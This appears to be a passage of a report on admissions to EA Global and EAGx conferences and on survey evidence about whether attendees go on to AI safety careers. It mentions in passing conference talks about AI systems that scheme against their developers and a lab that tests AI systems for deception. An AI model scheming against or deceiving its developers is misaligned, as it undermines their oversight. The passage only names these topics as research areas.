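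In 2022 Nathan confirmed that no conference in either series was open to all. EA Summits now fill much of that gap for beginners. They would have been little use to the physician, who had been involved for more than a decade and wanted to meet people she could work with.

### Who shapes the movement's culture

Habryka objected to an open EA Global mainly because he thought the effective altruism movement was most likely to fail by developing a culture unsuited to its aims and then being unable to change course. He saw admissions as one of the few ways to steer that culture. When someone suggested that funding, open criticism and private coordination among leaders could steer it instead, he answered that all three were getting weaker because money came from more sources, fewer people were writing frank criticism, and the leadership had grown too large to agree on much.

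But at EA Global, CEA does the steering, and one commenter doubted that CEA could know who would be good for the culture and feared that it would make everyone more alike. They preferred an open EA Global surrounded by many small selective groups, so that no single organisation acted as kingmaker. Another commenter pointed out that committed vegans hadn't disappeared when vegan circles began to welcome people who only eat less meat.

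In 2019 Habryka himself wrote that people treat attendance at EA Global as a sign of who belongs to the movement, and that he wanted CEA to have less control over this. CEA staff doubted that attendance meant so much, since many highly involved people don't go. By 2022 Habryka wanted to let more people attend without applying if they belonged to certain groups or had some other obvious qualification. CEA would then make fewer of the admissions decisions, but the conference would stay selective. One commenter feared that this would look like a back door for insiders, and it would mostly help people who were likely to get in anyway.

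### Why CEA did not admit everyone after 2024

When CEA announced its 84% approval rate in late 2024, Alexander returned to the subject and asked why it didn't admit everyone except extremely poor fits. CEA was already accepting almost everyone, and it thought its reputation for strictness was putting good people off. He recognised that open admission might attract weaker applicants than the current ones, but saw no sign that a large number of people were waiting to get in.

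CEA expected that crowd to appear once applying had no downside, and it wasn't confident that enough of the good applicants who had been deterred would come to make up for it. If attendees became less suited to the event on average, people might mingle less and senior professionals might gradually stop coming. Hutton and Loughhead mention a milder version of the first problem at EAGxAustralasia in 2025, where the team struggled to market the conference widely without attracting many applications below its bar.

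Other commenters compared EA Global with business conferences, which admit anyone who pays. Those conferences usually cover their costs, whereas CEA spent about $1,300 per attendee in 2024 after ticket income. At that rate, admitting the roughly 540 people it refused would have cost up to $700,000, though probably less because some expenses are fixed. One commenter suggested a shorter application form for early applicants, with the full form only for those CEA was unsure about. CEA liked the idea but said it lacked the staff time for a more complicated process. Another commenter called the high approval rate a "spit in the face" to people who were turned down, since it is worse to fail a test that nearly everyone passes.

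No public dispute on the scale of 2022's seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. But according to *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, about half of first-time undergraduate applicants were refused, which weakens Alexander's premise that few people are left to let in. Open admission would mostly attract first-timers, so the 16% overall refusal rate probably understates how much the crowd would change. CEA could test the effects by admitting nearly everyone to one conference and comparing it with its other events on attendees' ratings of their meetings and the number of senior people who come back.

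## Do attendees move from EAGx to EA Global and into AI safety work?

Some people have gone from an EAGx into AI safety work, but nobody seems to have published how many do, or how many attend EA Global on the way. The two series suggest a three-step path. Someone who knows the basics goes to an EAGx and meets people in the field, gets into EA Global with a more definite plan, and then finds a grant, fellowship or job through people they meet there. There is little evidence for the first step, and the clearest published account of someone entering AI safety through an EAGx doesn't mention EA Global.

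Growth figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) don't show whether attendees move from EAGx to EA Global and into AI safety work. CEA tracks engagement in tiers, with high-impact jobs one level above EA Global. The number of people in the high-impact jobs tier grew from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, but CEA sorts everyone afresh each year and doesn't report how many people moved up. It also counts anyone in a higher tier as belonging to the lower ones, so a person who goes straight to EA Global appears in the EAGx tier too.

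The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counts someone in the jobs tier if they have a high-impact job, which it looks up on LinkedIn, and have had some contact with its programmes in the previous three years. Clicking a link in its newsletter counts as contact. About 30% of the tier's growth in 2025 came from people who already had such a job when they first engaged with CEA, and CEA doesn't claim credit for every career change among the rest. In February 2026, it had only just hired someone to build up its evaluation work, with career changes as a top priority.

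### How many EAGx attendees go on to EA Global

The closest published figure for how many EAGx attendees go on to EA Global is five years old. CEA (2021) found that 40% of the 1,091 people who attended the online conference EAGxVirtual in 2020, or about 440 people, came to EAG Reconnect or the EA Picnic in 2021. Because CEA counted those two events together, the figure doesn't show how many went on to EA Global.

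Many of the 2020 attendees were also closer to EA Global's audience than to the newer people EAGx is meant for. More than half said they had already taken significant action, such as changing career or spending 100 hours on a project. This group came back at the same 40% rate as everyone else, but the 129 attendees who worked for effective altruist organisations came back more often, at 57%.

To measure who stays involved, CEA matched people mainly by email address and found that 70% of those 129 employees had used at least one of its services again. When CEA looked up the rest by hand, only about six seemed to have left for good. So people who don't come to the next conference may well still be working in the field.

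No later figure seems to be public, although CEA could probably calculate one, since people apply to both series through the same account. At EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, 53% of attendees were at their first EAGx, according to Herbert, so nearly half had been to one before. CEA doesn't insist that people attend the two series in a fixed order, and it encourages the student groups it mentors to send committed members to either kind of conference.

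One person who attended an EAGx and later EA Global found the EAGx more useful. Their first EAGx led them into a career in community building, and they thought they would probably have ended up in an unrelated field without it. They learned a lot and made useful contacts at EA Global in London, but that conference affected their career much less, perhaps because they had already made their main career decision by then.

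### What EAGx attendees reported

CEA's Ollie Base, who ran the programme that supports EAGx, published the most detailed study of its results in July 2023. He surveyed about 500 people three to eight months after they attended an EAGx or a small retreat in the second half of 2022. He listed five EAGx conferences, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley. He put total EAGx attendance at 3,568 and the cost at about $880 per person.

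EAGx attendees reported an average of 7.1 new connections, meaning people they now felt comfortable asking for a favour. They thought 3.0 of these might speed up their path to impact, for example by leading to a job or a joint project. These figures seem to include EAGxVirtual, which had much lower averages (3.7 and 1.5). The in-person conferences averaged 7.8 and 3.3.

Base also read every written answer and scored what the event had led to:

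| What the attendee reported | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas | 50 |
| Getting an internship, job or full-time grant at an effective altruist organisation | 20 |
| Shifting their focus to one of those cause areas | 10 |
| Meeting someone they intend to work with | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspires them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously | 1 |

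He then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. In-person EAGx attendees averaged 1.1 points, about the score for one inspiring conversation. Many answers scored zero, and the top three stories at each event made up 20% to 55% of its total.

Base acknowledged that part of that concentration comes from the scale, which counts a project 50 times as much as an inspiring conversation. One reader said they would much prefer 50 people who took a cause more seriously to one new project. Base replied that he had in mind projects that gave at least two people full-time work for several months, and that he had rarely used the top score. When another reader asked him to test the scale, he lowered every score above 5 to 5. This changed only 18 answers, all from EAGx attendees, but raised the cost per point at EAGx from $1,219 to $1,639.

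This mattered for his main conclusion that EAGx gave better value than retreats. The seven retreats cost about $1,573 per person and produced similar numbers of connections, so EAGx's advantage came mainly from its lower cost. With the high scores reduced, retreats cost about $1,724 per point and the difference nearly disappeared. Base did not include EA Global, so his study can't show whether a person gains more from moving up to it or from going to another EAGx.

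In one of the top stories, an EAGxSingapore attendee said that without the conference they would never have got funding for independent alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. They also said they would not have had the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a research training programme, which accepted them. They took the last step of the path, from a conference to a grant and a fellowship, within months of the EAGx. Another attendee had met AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field, explore research agendas and plan their travel in the US. Base gave that story between 1 and 5 points, which seems low if the person stays in the field.

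Base, who now goes by Ollie Rodriguez, published a companion analysis of the same answers, *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (Rodriguez, 2023). He found that people mentioned learning about careers and ideas more often than connections, even though the survey had asked about connections directly. He still thought organisers should concentrate on connections, because people can learn about careers online but have few other chances to meet each other.

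In the most recent detailed EAGx report, on Amsterdam, Herbert counted 10 new connections per attendee and 57 pledges to donate, 26 of them for at least 10% of income and 31 for a trial period. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, expected them to bring in about $2.9 million over the donors' lifetimes and credited $436,000 of that to the conference. Herbert gives no figures for jobs, grants or fellowships. AI was prominent in the programme, though. The first headline session in the line-up posted on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum was a talk by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours on when transformative AI will arrive.

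### A survey that found no change

The organisers of EAGxAustralia 2023 instead asked attendees about their behaviour and attitudes before the conference and again about six months later. They didn't ask what the conference had changed, because most attendees enjoy a conference and want to believe it helped, so they tend to answer generously. The organisers put the same questions to people who hadn't attended, most of them from the local movement's mailing list and Facebook groups, and compared how much each group had changed.

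Both surveys were completed by 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. The 20 numerical questions covered:

- how many events people had attended, how many people in the movement they could ask for a favour, and how much they had donated
- how important effective altruism was to their life, and how they ranked eight causes, including AI risk
- when they had last done things such as volunteering, reading the movement's forum, or applying for a grant or job

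Only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees' donations rose by an average of A$43 over six months, while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263. The organisers thought this was due to timing, because some people donate once a year, around the end of the Australian tax year in June, and only the first survey covered that month. Neither group changed much on anything else, and the organisers said they could rule out effects larger than about 20% for most measures.

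The result for connections is the hardest to reconcile with Base's. Before the conference, attendees knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement they could ask for a favour. If each had gained seven or eight more and kept them, that number should have risen by more than half. Perhaps attendees lost touch with their new contacts, or people count more generously when asked about a conference they have just enjoyed. One person who had attended about five conferences wrote that, after six months, they would ask almost nobody they had met there for a favour. Yet when Base asked his attendees again months later, they gave about the same number as at the event.

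The sample was small. A researcher who works on surveys of the movement calculated that, with groups of this size, a study would detect a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales only about 23% of the time. A difference that size could mean that a fifth of attendees had moved up one step, such as from doing something monthly to weekly. To detect it 80% of the time, the organisers would have needed about 200 people in each group.

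CEA's events team welcomed the study but didn't expect to change its approach because of it. The team thought the sample was too small. It also said that it mainly wants EAGx to lead to concrete changes of plan, such as new roles and collaborations, and that much of the value comes from a few people. It acknowledged that it often claims EAGx changes behaviour and attitudes, and that the result is evidence against this. It was also interested to see that donations and connections hadn't risen, because it does want EAGx to increase both.

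A survey like this could easily miss a few large successes. About 4% of the EAGx answers in Base's study scored more than 5 points. At that rate, a group of 38 would include one or two such people, with about a one-in-five chance of including none. Even if one attendee went from 0 to 5, the full scale for recent activities, the group's average would rise by only 0.13. The average for job applications might even fall, since someone who found a job soon after the conference would probably have stopped applying by the second survey.

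Some people were also already as involved as they could be. One commenter had been donating half their income and helping to run a local group, and later switched to leading a team in biosecurity. They thought this change in how they spent their time made them far more useful, but it would hardly have shown up in answers to most of the survey's questions.

Another critic pointed out that regular attendees may benefit from a conference every year and so show no change from one year to the next. The organisers replied that if the benefit faded within months, attendees should still have been more active in the six months after the conference than in the six months before it. That is a fair answer for short-lived boosts to motivation, and the survey gives some evidence against those, but it gives very little evidence about whether a handful of people found AI safety jobs.

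As a better test, the organisers suggested that larger conferences randomly admit half of about 60 borderline applicants and follow both groups. But borderline applicants may not benefit most, and randomly rejecting strong applicants instead would be unfair to them and bad for the conference. People who were accepted but couldn't come might be a more practical control group. EAGxAustralia had too few of them, but CEA could combine data from several conferences.

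### What EA Global offers people who want to work on AI safety

EA Global is probably a better place to find work than EAGx, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) selects applicants partly for their career plans and invites staff from relevant organisations. The Bay Area conference of February 2024 came closest to a professional conference on AI safety. CEA designed it for people working, or planning to work, on global catastrophic risks, and 820 people attended. Talks covered engineered pandemics and AI systems that scheme against their developers.

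Of the 184 people who answered the Centre for Effective Altruism's survey, 37% found the conference more valuable than a normal EA Global and 9% found it less valuable. Some complained that it focused too much on AI compared with other catastrophic risks. A couple of first-time attendees with more than 15 years' work experience said they had come because of the theme. Attendees booked 6.7 meetings each in the app, compared with an average of 5.2 in 2023, but made slightly fewer new connections.

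| Average per attendee | New connections | Impactful connections |
|---|---|---|
| In-person EAGx, late 2022 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| EA Global, 2023 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| EA Global Bay Area, 2024 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| EAGxAmsterdam, 2025 | 10 | Not published |

EA Global has only a small lead in these numbers, and Amsterdam matched it on new connections. The comparison is rough because Base's EAGx figures draw partly or wholly on answers given months later, while the EA Global figures come from surveys taken right after the event. The counts also don't show who the connections were, and someone looking for a job would probably get more from one research manager with a vacancy than from several other students.

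Senior people attend EA Global. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) describes more than 25 one-to-one meetings at the Bay Area conference and a related summit, mostly with senior managers and researchers. Todd was already well known in the field, so a newcomer probably wouldn't get the same meetings. At EA Global London in May 2026, a team from the research lab MIT FutureTech (2026) met people from the AI research group Epoch, the UK government's AI safety institute, the World Bank, Rethink Priorities and the funder Longview Philanthropy. The lab reported a lot of interest in its research, but no hires or grants.

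Journalists haven't answered this question either. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes attendees of October's EA Global in New York. One of them, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes, was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI but now thinks its safety work has been valuable. The report doesn't connect his change of mind to a conference or describe any recruitment at the event.

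EA Global can also affect a career long after any follow-up survey. Angelina Li volunteered at the 2017 Boston conference, and the director of events at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) noted her name as someone who had done well. Five years later, Li recalls in CEA's anniversary collection, the director asked her to consider joining the events team. Li went to work on conferences, not AI safety, but the same could happen in any field where people hire those they remember.

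### How people in the field say they got there

Another approach is to ask people who already work on these risks what influenced them. In 2023 the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff of AI companies and of research and policy organisations. One of its grantmakers published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). When asked to name the four most important influences on their career, without a list to choose from, 12% of respondents mentioned EA Global or EAGx. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%.

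In a 2026 job advert, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) cites a higher figure from a Coefficient Giving survey, in which a third of respondents said EA Global and EAGx had helped them significantly in working out what to do with their careers. Both figures can be right, since a conference can help someone a lot without being among the four biggest influences on their career. Neither figure separates the two series, so they can't show whether EAGx or EA Global had more effect.

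Coefficient Giving also funds CEA, and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that the answers mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. The field and the number of training programmes that lead into it have both grown a lot since then.

The same grantmaker also collected the career histories of some people she thinks are doing high-impact work. The summaries mention retreats, boot camps and student groups, but neither EA Global nor EAGx. One student joined a reading group at Harvard, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, and applied to MATS (formerly SERI MATS). He did the programme at Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works, and stayed on. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, started with a book someone handed him in his first week at university. The summaries are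 short and may leave out a conference that helped, but they show that people can enter the field without going from EAGx to EA Global.

No one seems to have surveyed AI safety staff in 2025 or 2026 about which conferences they attended before they were hired. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is the closest source. Barnes and Todd asked the heads of 38 organisations whom they wanted to hire and how applicants could build their skills. The answers are useful to job seekers but don't cover the histories of the people those organisations hired.
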